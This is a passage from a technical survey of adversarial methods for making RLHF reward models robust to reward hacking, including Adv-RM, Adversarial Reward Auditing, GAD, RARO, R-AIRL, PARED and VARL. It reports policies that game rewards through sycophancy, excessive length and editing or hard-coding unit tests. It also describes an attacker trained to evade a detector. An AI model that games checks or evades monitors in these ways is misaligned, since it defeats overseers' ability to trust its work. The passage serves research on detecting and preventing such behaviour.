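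Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed. The score on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferred responses, rose from 83.29 to 83.99. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on difficult chat comparisons and 1.3 on reasoning, but fell by 1.1 on easier chat and 0.3 on safety. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which training checkpoints to keep, so the 0.7-point gain is best read as no loss of accuracy. A large gain would be surprising anyway, because the new pairs concern responses unlike the ordinary ones in the benchmark.

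When attacks stop succeeding, the reward model may have few serious errors left, or this attacker may no longer be able to find them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that the Adv-RM experiments did not include standard attacks on the retrained models.

### Errors that both reward models share

Training does not reward the attacker for producing the fourth response in the table of invented examples, a poor one that both reward models score highly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The errors of two reward models can be written as e₁ = s + d and e₂ = s − d, where s is the shared part and d is the individual part. The disagreement is 2d, whatever s is. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point for any number of judges. Disagreement measures only the errors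 specific to each judge, while a policy that maximizes their average score can exploit the error they share.

How much this matters depends on how different the reward models are. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models with different pretraining generalized better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. In Adv-RM's synthetic setting, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, which is close to the least favourable choice. For its attacks on the three large models, Adv-RM used a separately developed second reward model.

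Policies do find shared errors in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems, with several language models judging its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' combined reward kept rising, as the policy settled on faulty reasoning patterns that most judges endorsed.

The attacker in Adv-RM can find only errors that r₂ does not share, so each of the two rounds removes only errors of that kind. The errors left at the end are therefore likely to be ones that r₂ shares, and a policy that later trains on the reward model can still exploit them.

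Other methods avoid the second reward model by getting their labels elsewhere. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), labels a response good or bad according to which policy wrote it. It starts with a policy trained on the human comparisons. At each step, it considers only this policy's most likely tokens (words or parts of words) and picks one that lowers the reward model's score. The result should be a good response with a low score. To get bad responses with high scores, REFORM trains another policy on the comparisons with the labels reversed and picks tokens that raise the score.

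REFORM looks for errors by generating new responses for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best. It keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair, then retrains the reward model from scratch. REFORM doesn't need to train an attacker with reinforcement learning, and unlike Adv-RM, it tries to correct underrated good responses as well as overrated bad ones. Its weakness is that choosing low-scoring tokens can make a good response worse, since the reward model is usually right. Pathmanathan and Huang used GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 to check how often the responses kept their intended quality, but they trained on the automatic labels.

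When answers can be checked, the labels can come from the task itself. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns correct reasoning steps into subtly incorrect ones, and a reward model that scores individual steps learns to detect them. Each step has a ground-truth label for whether it is correct, so the generator can expose even errors that all available reward models share. Most requests to a chat assistant have no such label.

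### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model as it is and train a detector to run beside it. An attacker policy called the Hacker trains with PPO to get high scores from the frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's last internal layer and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine rather than an exploit. The Hacker's reward is:

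r(x, y) + 0.5 · log A(x, y), minus a KL penalty

The two train in alternation, so the Hacker learns to avoid detection while the Auditor learns to recognize its newer exploits.

The Auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. The genuine examples are preferred responses from the human comparisons, checked against a measure of true performance for each task. The exploits must come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses are actually good. Beigi and colleagues therefore rate each Hacker response by (1 − C) · G and use the highly rated ones as exploits. G is the Hacker response's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C compares two directions inside the reward model, one from the rejected response to the preferred response and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's.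 It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does, and the rating is 0.2. If C is 0.2, the high score comes from something else, and the rating is 1.6.

When the main policy trains, a frozen copy of the Auditor reduces suspect rewards:

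gated reward = r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

The Auditor's output A averaged 0.89 on 500 genuine responses and 0.21 on 500 exploits, all of which the reward model scored highly. The reward model's averages were nearly the same, at 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. However, the genuine responses came from the same collection as the Auditor's positive examples, and the two groups had different writers. Some of the separation may come from recognizing the Hacker's style.

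Multiplying the reward by the gate punishes exploits only if the scores are positive, a drawback that Beigi and colleagues do not discuss. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and shrinking a negative score towards zero raises it. The gate's strength also changes if every score shifts by a constant. Beigi and colleagues' cutoff of 0.85 for a high score suggests that they had rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, but the scale would need checking again with another reward model.

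The Auditor mainly detects the kinds of exploit it has trained on. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing scores 0.5. When the Auditor was tested on the same task it had trained on, its AUC averaged 0.82 across three tasks. An Auditor trained on sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) also detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between code gaming (tampering with tests or hard-coding the expected outputs) and the other two exploits gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.62.

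Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses, and report that policies exploited it more than they exploited the gated reward. They attribute this to the Auditor's "continuous, real-time gating", and call retraining a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. This explanation is doubtful because the Auditor is frozen by the time these policies are trained, so r · A^γ is as fixed as the retrained reward model. A more likely reason is that the Auditor learned over many rounds against a Hacker trained to evade it, while the reward model learned from the Hacker's responses only after those rounds had ended.

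Shared errors may be less of a problem for the Auditor than for Adv-RM, since it does not depend on two reward models disagreeing. But the Auditor cannot detect an exploit that the reward model's internal layer does not distinguish from a good answer, or one that differs from the rejected response in the same direction as the preferred response does. Beigi and colleagues add that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies.

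### Training on edited text

Tamber and colleagues do not use an attacker policy. They study models that score text, including reward models and the search models that rank web passages. They count it as an error if a response's score rises after someone swaps letters in it or inserts an irrelevant sentence, so they can label errors without judging the response's quality.

During training, they edit each response in a batch once and add a penalty whenever the edited version scores higher:

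penalty = w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

If the original scores 1.0 and the edited version scores 1.4, the penalty is 0.16w, but there is no penalty if the edited version scores 0.8. The edits are random changes to characters and words, token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradient, or inserted sentences. Another form of training shifts the tokens' numerical representations slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the reward model to still rank the pair correctly.

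To test the results, they edited rejected responses from 100 prompts until they outscored the preferred response, for up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step. For inserted sentences, any rise in the preferred response's score counted as a success. These are the success rates against reward models with three billion parameters:

| Training | Random edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-looking swaps | Inserted sentences |
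|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Perturbed representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Protection against one attack often did little against another. None of the training methods stopped swaps that another language model had proposed as natural replacements. The combined method raised the average number of steps this attack needed from 49 to 83, and lost only 0.4 points of ordinary accuracy. So even if a reward model resists one attacker after Adv-RM's two rounds, it may still be easy to attack in another way.

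Edits such as swapped letters and irrelevant sentences cover only part of what a policy can exploit. They don't cover a fluent answer with an invented citation, for example. Tamber and colleagues nevertheless found that a language-model judge preferred policies trained on the combined reward models, so reward models that resist crude edits also seem to resist some of the exploits that policies find on their own.

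### How an attacker differs from the deployed policy

In the relative-score game, the reward model's opponent is the deployed policy, so the reward model also lowers the scores of good responses unless the human comparisons prevent it. Adv-RM rewards its attacker for responses that a second reward model scores low, so treating those responses as bad is safer, and it remains safe however much the deployed policy improves.

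The Hacker falls between the two. Its reward does not favour poor responses, so it can also succeed by writing good ones, which the Auditor must filter out. When Beigi and colleagues gave the Hacker the gated reward that the main policy later receives, the yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44 because the Hacker drifted towards ordinary good answers. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding a policy for good answers is an inefficient way to find a reward model's errors.

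A separately trained attacker may find errors that the deployed policy would never exploit, whereas a game with that policy corrects the errors it is exploiting at the time. In the Adv-RM experiments, the overtrained policy drifted into heavy formatting, but the attacker found gibberish and missing punctuation. If both reward models overrate heavy formatting, Adv-RM will miss the error that the policy learns to exploit. Edited text is even further from what the policy writes, because no model chooses the edits based on the policy's behaviour.

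Adv-RM, the Auditor and the text-scoring methods all finish before the main policy trains, so the reward stays fixed during that training. But these methods can't respond if the policy finds a new exploit partway through. Developers could periodically restart the attacker from the current policy, which would bring the search closer to the responses the policy produces, but none of these experiments did so.

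The guarantees for the min-max objective do not apply to any of these methods, because the models do not compete over the same relative score. Adv-RM's attacker maximizes one quantity, its reward model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, and the deployed policy maximizes the resulting score without taking part in the game. A failed attack therefore does not give a lower bound on that policy's quality.

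## Games that use demonstrations as the reference responses

The data-fit term in the min-max game requires human comparisons. Many tasks have no comparisons, but they often have demonstrations, which are good responses from people or a stronger model. Several recent methods therefore drop the data-fit term and use demonstrations as the reference responses. A discriminator learns to score the demonstrations above samples from the current policy, and the policy trains on that score. The discriminator's opponent is again the policy that developers want to deploy, not a separate attacker.

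### Turning a classifier into a reward

A discriminator takes a prompt and a response and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. Its usual training loss is −log D for a demonstration and −log(1 − D) for a policy sample. Suppose that it sees equal numbers of each, that demonstrators produce a response with probability ρ, and that the policy produces it with probability π. The average loss on that response is proportional to −ρ · log D − π · log(1 − D), which is lowest when:

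D = ρ / (ρ + π),  or equivalently  log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ / π)

The left-hand side of the second equation is the log-odds, and it can serve directly as the reward. It is also the reward that APO's golden–sample pairs would give without the human comparisons. Some methods use log D or D itself, which rank responses in the same order but space the scores differently. With three possible responses, the values might be:

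| Response | Demonstrators produce it | Policy produces it | D | Log-odds | log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| B | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 0.14 | −1.79 | −1.95 |

If the discriminator stayed fixed, the policy would get the most reward by always producing B, although demonstrators choose A twice as often. Updating the discriminator prevents this. Once the policy produces B 90% of the time, D for B falls to 0.25 and its log-odds to −1.10. When the policy's probabilities match the demonstrators', D is 0.5 for every response and the reward no longer favours any of them.

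### What is lost without comparisons

The formula doesn't take quality into account, so C would score lowest even if it were the best of the three responses, and without human comparisons nothing corrects this.

Inferring quality from demonstrations also requires a stronger assumption about people than inferring it from comparisons. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the standard model of demonstrations assumes demonstrators have complete information about the available choices. If they do, a response they never write is probably a poor one. But someone writing an answer hasn't considered every alternative, whereas a labeller comparing two answers only has to judge those two.

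Another drawback is that the discriminator can use any difference between the demonstrations and the policy's responses to tell them apart, including length and formatting. Comparisons would provide evidence about which differences people care about. The discriminator's score also changes with the policy, so it is less useful as a lasting measure of quality. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the learned reward depends on which policy samples the discriminator trains against.

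Under the earlier assumptions, the exact solution is still no worse on average than the reference responses, but nothing in the objective pushes the policy above that level.

### Teacher models and expert answers

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the abilities of a larger one, the teacher. Developers can usually see a commercial teacher's text but not its probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on that text as the dominant approach. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a game in which the teacher's answers are the reference responses.

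GAD's discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output for the score. It trains with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs where the teacher's answer counts as the winner. This is APO's loss without the human comparisons. The student trains with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards each response relative to others for the same prompt. Both models update on every batch.

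Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher for five Qwen and Llama students with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and took 200,000 prompts from real chats. GPT-4o scored the students' answers against its own. GAD beat supervised fine-tuning for every student on all four test sets. On held-out prompts from the training source, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD.

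The teacher scored 51.7 on the same test, but the comparison is weak evidence that the student became better. Language-model judges often favour longer answers, and the student's averaged 439 tokens to the teacher's 329. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose which training checkpoint to report. The extra length also shows that the discriminator was far from exact, since an exact one would have penalized answers a third longer than the teacher's.

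Ye and colleagues compared fixed and updated discriminators in GAD. For the fixed version, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers, trained a discriminator on the student's responses for two passes through the data, and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the student began exploiting the frozen discriminator, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With an updated discriminator, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. Updating the discriminator may also explain why GAD works without human comparisons, while APO's reward model, which stayed fixed for a whole round of policy training, was too inaccurate without them.

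Supervised fine-tuning is also difficult for reasoning tasks because demonstrations often contain an answer but not the reasoning behind it. Computing the probability of an answer then requires summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shows that a game can avoid computing this sum. With a KL penalty on the policy, raising the reward of expert answers and lowering that of the policy's answers follows the gradient of the expert answers' likelihood. The policy can then learn its own reasoning by reinforcement learning.

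RARO uses a discriminator that reasons in words before deciding. Judging one answer at a time worked poorly, because the verdict becomes random as the policy approaches the expert, and the policy then trains on noise. RARO's discriminator instead sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In one of the best settings on mathematics, it received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie had the higher expected reward whenever it was less than 55% sure. The policy received a reward of 1 if the discriminator mistook its answer for the expert's, and a fraction of 1 for a tie.

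The experiments used Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the task was to combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems, and in the poetry task GPT-5 judged whether the policy's poem was better than an expert's:

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
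| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry wins, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | None available |

RARO came close to training with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, on Countdown, where checking is easy. It was nearly nine points behind on DeepMath, where checking an answer can require solving the problem. The smallest model's DeepMath accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% without the pairwise comparison, and from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties. RARO uses one network as both policy and discriminator, which saves memory but may cause the discriminator to miss the mistakes that the policy tends to make.

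### R-AIRL: rewards for expert reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. R-AIRL trains a discriminator to score individual tokens of a solution and uses its log-odds as the reward.

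A discriminator that only separated expert solutions from the policy's could succeed by recognizing the expert's style. R-AIRL therefore changes what counts as a good or bad example:

- Good examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solution that reaches the same final answer as the expert's.
- Bad examples are policy solutions with a different final answer and expert solutions into which the researchers have inserted errors.

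Both sides now contain text in both styles, so style alone does little to help the discriminator tell them apart. The discriminator can score only the last token of each solution, every fifteenth token, or every token.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three models on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) and MedReason (clinical questions). People wrote the GSM8K demonstrations, and language models generated the others. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, with the fine-tuned model first and R-AIRL with last-token scoring second:

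| Task | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.1 / 85.8 | 66.6 / 80.6 | 76.6 / 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.1 / 48.5 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 53.9 / 55.6 |
| MedReason | 65.4 / 67.1 | 79.5 / 77.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

R-AIRL was better in seven of the nine cases, but only the GSM8K gains are large. The other four gains are below two points, and each score has an uncertainty of about two points. Part of the GSM8K gap could also come from fine-tuning making the models worse, which can't be ruled out because the main comparison has no scores for the models before fine-tuning. In Cai and colleagues' DeepMath experiment, fine-tuning did lower the 7-billion-parameter model's score, from 44.2% to 42.3%.

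Scoring every token was riskier, and Qwen2.5 reached only 38.4% on GSM8K this way, far below the fine-tuned model. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in individual scores, which add noise to the reward. They also report runs in which the learned reward rose but accuracy did not.

The learned reward was also useful after training. Choosing the solution it scored highest out of 16 beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the Qwen2.5 policy that had reached only 38.4%, which left a lot of room for improvement. The reward could also locate errors that the researchers had inserted into correct solutions. With Llama, the reward's sharpest drop fell within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

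R-AIRL needs no separate verifier, but it checks whether the policy's final answer matches the expert's, which is close to what a verifier does on questions with one right answer. This check would be harder to apply to an essay, and the experiments include no open-ended tasks. The policy could also exploit the check, because a solution with faulty reasoning counts as a good example if its final answer matches. If the expert's answer is wrong, a correct solution counts as a bad example.

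### PARED: comparing only chosen features

Another way to keep a discriminator from relying on irrelevant differences is to hide them. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) gives the discriminator only eight numbers for each response. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five describe the response's topics, and one is its length. The method, PARED, uses a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products as its discriminator. The reward is log D, and researchers can read the weight of each feature directly.

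In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for prompts from the HH dataset, half for adult users and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but one policy served both. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained policies' responses with those of the original model, in both orders. An important baseline, called direct reward, simply maximized the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. These are the win rates against the original model, excluding ties:

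| Training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO after fine-tuning reached 82.0% with Qwen. PARED without fine-tuning reached only 72.1%, so in this experiment PARED worked better as an addition to fine-tuning than as a replacement for it. With UltraFeedback prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED scored higher without fine-tuning (71.7%) than after it (66.6%).

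Wiliński and colleagues also compared fixed and updated discriminators. In the fine-tuned Qwen runs, the fixed discriminator had learned to rate longer responses as more likely to be demonstrations. The policy's average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator nearly always ranked the policy's responses above the demonstrations. Refitting it on recent samples kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%.

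Removing length from the discriminator's inputs worked almost as well. With the other seven features, the win rate was 83.7% with a fixed discriminator and 84.6% with an updated one. Updating therefore helped mainly because one of the discriminator's inputs was easy to exploit. Developers may not need to update as often if they can identify such features in advance.

PARED can't detect a fault that none of its eight numbers reflects. It doesn't penalize an invented fact if the Gemma evaluator rates the response as helpful, so the policy can still exploit the evaluator's errors. The two quality scores also add judgments that the demonstrations do not contain. The win rates come from a single language-model judge, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect that judge's bias toward certain styles or lengths.

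### VARL: counting the score only for correct answers

VARL is a method for tasks that have a verifier but where correctness is only part of what people want. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals:

reward = D if the verifier accepts the response, and 0 if it rejects it

The reward uses D rather than log-odds because the reward for a correct response must not fall below zero. With log-odds, a correct answer as unusual as response C in the first table would get −1.79, and the policy would earn more by giving a wrong answer. Because of the multiplication, the discriminator's scores for incorrect responses never affect the reward, so it can train on correct responses alone.

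In the bug-fixing experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model repaired Python programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations and unit tests as the verifier. Training with VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the model's edits were about as small as people's. Training on the unit tests alone reached a similar accuracy, but the policy often rewrote the whole program despite instructions not to. Supervised fine-tuning and training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did little to improve accuracy.

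The failure of VARL's discriminator alone seems to conflict with the accuracy gains of RARO and R-AIRL. The results probably differ because RARO and R-AIRL compare the policy's answer with an expert's answer to the same question, which provides information about correctness. VARL's discriminator receives one program at a time and would have to determine whether it was correct without that comparison.

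For story writing, the "verifier" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. The discriminator saw only a summary of the story's plot, style and tone, because a version that read the full text relied heavily on length and made training unstable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not used in training. A policy trained only on the verifier's verdicts won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

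The experiment most relevant to reward hacking trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with a flawed verifier. The policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return the test file unchanged, but the verifier ran whatever test file the policy returned. Policies trained on this verifier alone learned to edit the tests. Their hacking rate stayed above 96% with KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, while VARL's was 1%. VARL also raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with the correct tests. Adding D to the verifier's reward was less effective than multiplying the two, because a hacked solution still earned the verifier's point.

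Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognize edited tests once they became common among the policy's responses. About 10% of the demonstrations contained the same hack, so a policy that matched them exactly would also hack about 10% of the time. The 1% rate is therefore lower than the theory of the game predicts. A hack might well survive if it were more common in the demonstrations, or if it was not visible to the discriminator, such as a story that flatters the judge but has an ordinary summary.

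### Resembling the reference and being better

The main objection to all these games is that a policy can resemble its references without being better than they are. The problem becomes acute if the policy surpasses its demonstrators. Suppose demonstrators answer correctly 80% of the time and the policy 95%, and the discriminator can tell answers apart only by whether they are correct. Its output D is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95), or 0.46, for a correct answer, and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 0.80, for a wrong one. The reward is therefore higher for wrong answers, because a wrong answer is more likely than a correct one to have come from a demonstrator.

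In most of these experiments, the demonstrators were much stronger than the policy, so the policy was far from the limit set by the demonstrations. A 7-billion-parameter policy that loses three quarters of its comparisons with expert poems can still learn a lot by imitation. The objection matters more for the strongest available models, as it does with APO. RARO's ties reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the discriminator earns its reward for identifying the expert's answer even when the policy's answer is better.

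A verifier removes the perverse incentive in the example, since VARL gives no reward for a wrong answer. The policy can then become correct more often than the demonstrators, while the discriminator still pushes its style towards theirs. The experiments don't show this happening, though, and the verifier helps only with what it can check. R-AIRL's answer check doesn't help a policy surpass the expert's correctness, because it treats the expert's answer as correct.

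PARED limits the objection differently, by requiring the policy to match the demonstrations on only eight features. The policy is free to improve in other respects, though the reward doesn't encourage it to, and the demonstrations still set a ceiling on those eight. The direct-reward baseline removes that ceiling by maximizing the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores that PARED matches to the demonstrations. Maximizing was 12 points worse than matching for the fine-tuned Qwen model and 14 points better for Gemma. Imitation can therefore keep a policy from pushing a flawed score too far or from making real progress, and these results don't show how to predict which will happen.

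The references can also improve along with the policy. *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own correct solutions to mathematics problems as references and adds new ones during training. The discriminator learns to tell the steps of these solutions from those of current samples, and the policy trains on a weighted sum of the discriminator's log-odds and a reward for correct final answers. No outside expert limits the policy, but it must find a correct solution before it can imitate one. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose from 48.9 to 57.5, but this result does not separate the effect of the discriminator from that of the reward for correct answers.

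## Why alternating training becomes unstable, and what steadies it

APO, R-AIRL and VARL update two models in turn, and each update changes the objective that the other model faces. A step that improves one model's objective can therefore undo the other's progress, and the pair can circle a solution without reaching it. Small enough steps do make progress when a single model lowers a fixed loss. PET avoids the instability because only the reward model trains during its game.

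### A game that circles its solution

The earlier two-response game shows the problem in its simplest form. The references are half A and half B. Let x be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and let y be the policy's probability of producing A, minus one half. Without the data-fit term, the relative score is f(x, y) = xy. The reward model changes x to lower f, and the policy changes y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where the reward model scores A and B equally and the policy matches the references' even split.

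Suppose the reward model starts by scoring response A above response B, and the policy produces both equally often. The policy shifts towards A, so the reward model reduces A's lead. By the time the lead reaches zero, the policy is producing A too often, and the reward model keeps lowering A's score until B is ahead. The policy then shifts towards B, and the same thing happens in reverse.

If both models take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the updates are:

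new x = x − ηy,  new y = y + ηx

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each such step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps. If the models alternate, so that the policy responds to the new x, the distance stays bounded but doesn't shrink, and the pair circles the solution about once every 63 steps. Smaller simultaneous steps slow the outward spiral without stopping it. With η = 0.01, 1,000 steps go about as far around the solution as 100 steps with η = 0.1, but increase the distance by only 5%.

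A quadratic penalty on each player changes the result. The game becomes xy + (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y², and each penalty pulls its player back towards zero. These are the distances after 100 steps with η = 0.1, as multiples of the starting distance:

| Penalty weight μ | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.64 | About 1 |
| 0.04 | 1.11 | About 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | About 0.37 |

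With μ = 0.04, simultaneous steps still diverge because steps of 0.1 are too large for such a weak penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (not the group that introduced AdvPO) prove a more general version of this difference between simultaneous and alternating steps in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021). Near the solution of a game with such curvature on both sides, halving the penalties can quadruple the number of simultaneous steps required but only doubles the number of alternating steps. They also prove that curvature on one side can be enough if the interaction between the players affects every direction.

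In a min-max game for RLHF, the data-fit term and the KL penalty provide this pull. If labellers are evenly split between A and B, a data-fit weight of λ = 0.4 pulls on x about as strongly as μ = 0.1. But the data-fit term does not pull on scores that the comparisons leave undetermined, which are the ones the game is meant to lower, so only the KL penalty dampens the cycle for those scores. This is a reason to keep the penalty in alternating training even if the reward model is already pessimistic. Damani and colleagues found that their Llama story-writing policies did not train stably without a KL penalty, although their bug-fixing and arithmetic runs used none.

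Gidel and colleagues also study two remedies that leave the objective unchanged. The first averages the models' parameters over training. In the xy game, this average approaches the solution under alternating steps but diverges under simultaneous steps. The second, extrapolation, takes a trial step for both models, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. With η = 0.1, extrapolation reduces the distance to 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps, exactly as the penalty of 0.1 does for simultaneous steps.

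The two techniques improved standard quality scores on image GANs by 4% to 6%. They may help less in the methods covered here, which mostly alternate updates. Zhang and colleagues found that optimistic updates, which are closely related to extrapolation, helped GANs only when both networks updated simultaneously.

### What the two-number game leaves out

In the xy game, gradients are exact and each player changes its number directly. Language-model training estimates gradients from a limited number of samples, and a policy changes its probabilities through a neural network. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) analyses games with this kind of indirect control. Training can still cycle, but it can also stop before the pair reaches a solution, at a point where a network's output no longer responds to its parameters. Similarly, a policy's probabilities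 barely respond to its parameters when it almost never gives one of the responses. If a single parameter controls the odds of A against B, a small change in it moves A's probability 250 times less at 99.9% than at 50%.

Gidel and colleagues point out that a game between neural networks may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of parameter settings from which neither player can improve. This weakens the analogy more than noisy gradients do, because no optimizer can converge to an equilibrium that doesn't exist.

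Training can also become unstable when each model takes too many steps before switching. In the xy game, taking k steps per turn has the same effect as taking one step k times as large. With η = 0.1, alternating updates stay bounded up to about 20 steps per turn and diverge beyond that. APO's models each train for a full pass through their data before switching, so either one can move a long way against an outdated opponent. Penalties and small learning rates limit this movement, but we can't calculate a safe turn length for a language model from the xy game.

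Finally, a language model policy can go wrong in many directions, not just one as in the example, and this creates problems that do not appear in a game with two numbers.

### Score gaps without a limit

Cheng and colleagues replaced the linear relative score with the Bradley-Terry loss. The linear objective's gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 1 at any gap. The Bradley-Terry gradient shrinks as the gap grows, from 0.5 when the scores are equal to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.0067 at a gap of 5.

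Wasserstein GANs also use a linear objective, but they limit how quickly the discriminator's score can change between similar inputs. Cheng and colleagues note that APO's reward model has no such limit. With the linear objective, only the data-fit term and the short training time restrain the gap.

They tested both the loss and the data-fit term after one round:

| Reward model's training | Test accuracy | Calibration error |
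|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Golden–sample pairs only | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Both, with the linear loss | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| Both, Bradley-Terry, continued from the baseline | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Both, Bradley-Terry, restarted from LLaMA-7B | 66.73% | 0.033 |

Removing the data-fit term did the most damage. Without it, the reward model learned only to tell GPT-4's answers from the policy's, and it predicted which answers people preferred barely better than guessing, which would score 50%. Its predicted probabilities were also off by about 17 percentage points on average.

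The evidence against the linear loss is weaker. The model with the linear loss had twice the calibration error of the restarted model, but it may have started from the finished baseline, as the control did. Cheng and colleagues call its accuracy "slightly worse", which fits a comparison with 64.17% better than one with 66.73%. If that is the right comparison, the linear loss raised the calibration error only from 0.057 to 0.067. A gap also has little time to grow in one round, so the experiment doesn't show what the linear loss would do in a long run.

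### Continuing or restarting the reward model

At the start of each round, a developer can continue training the previous reward model or train a new one from the original language model. Cheng and colleagues tried both over three rounds. The continued model's calibration error rose from 0.057 to 0.087 and then 0.093, while the new models' errors stayed between 0.025 and 0.033.

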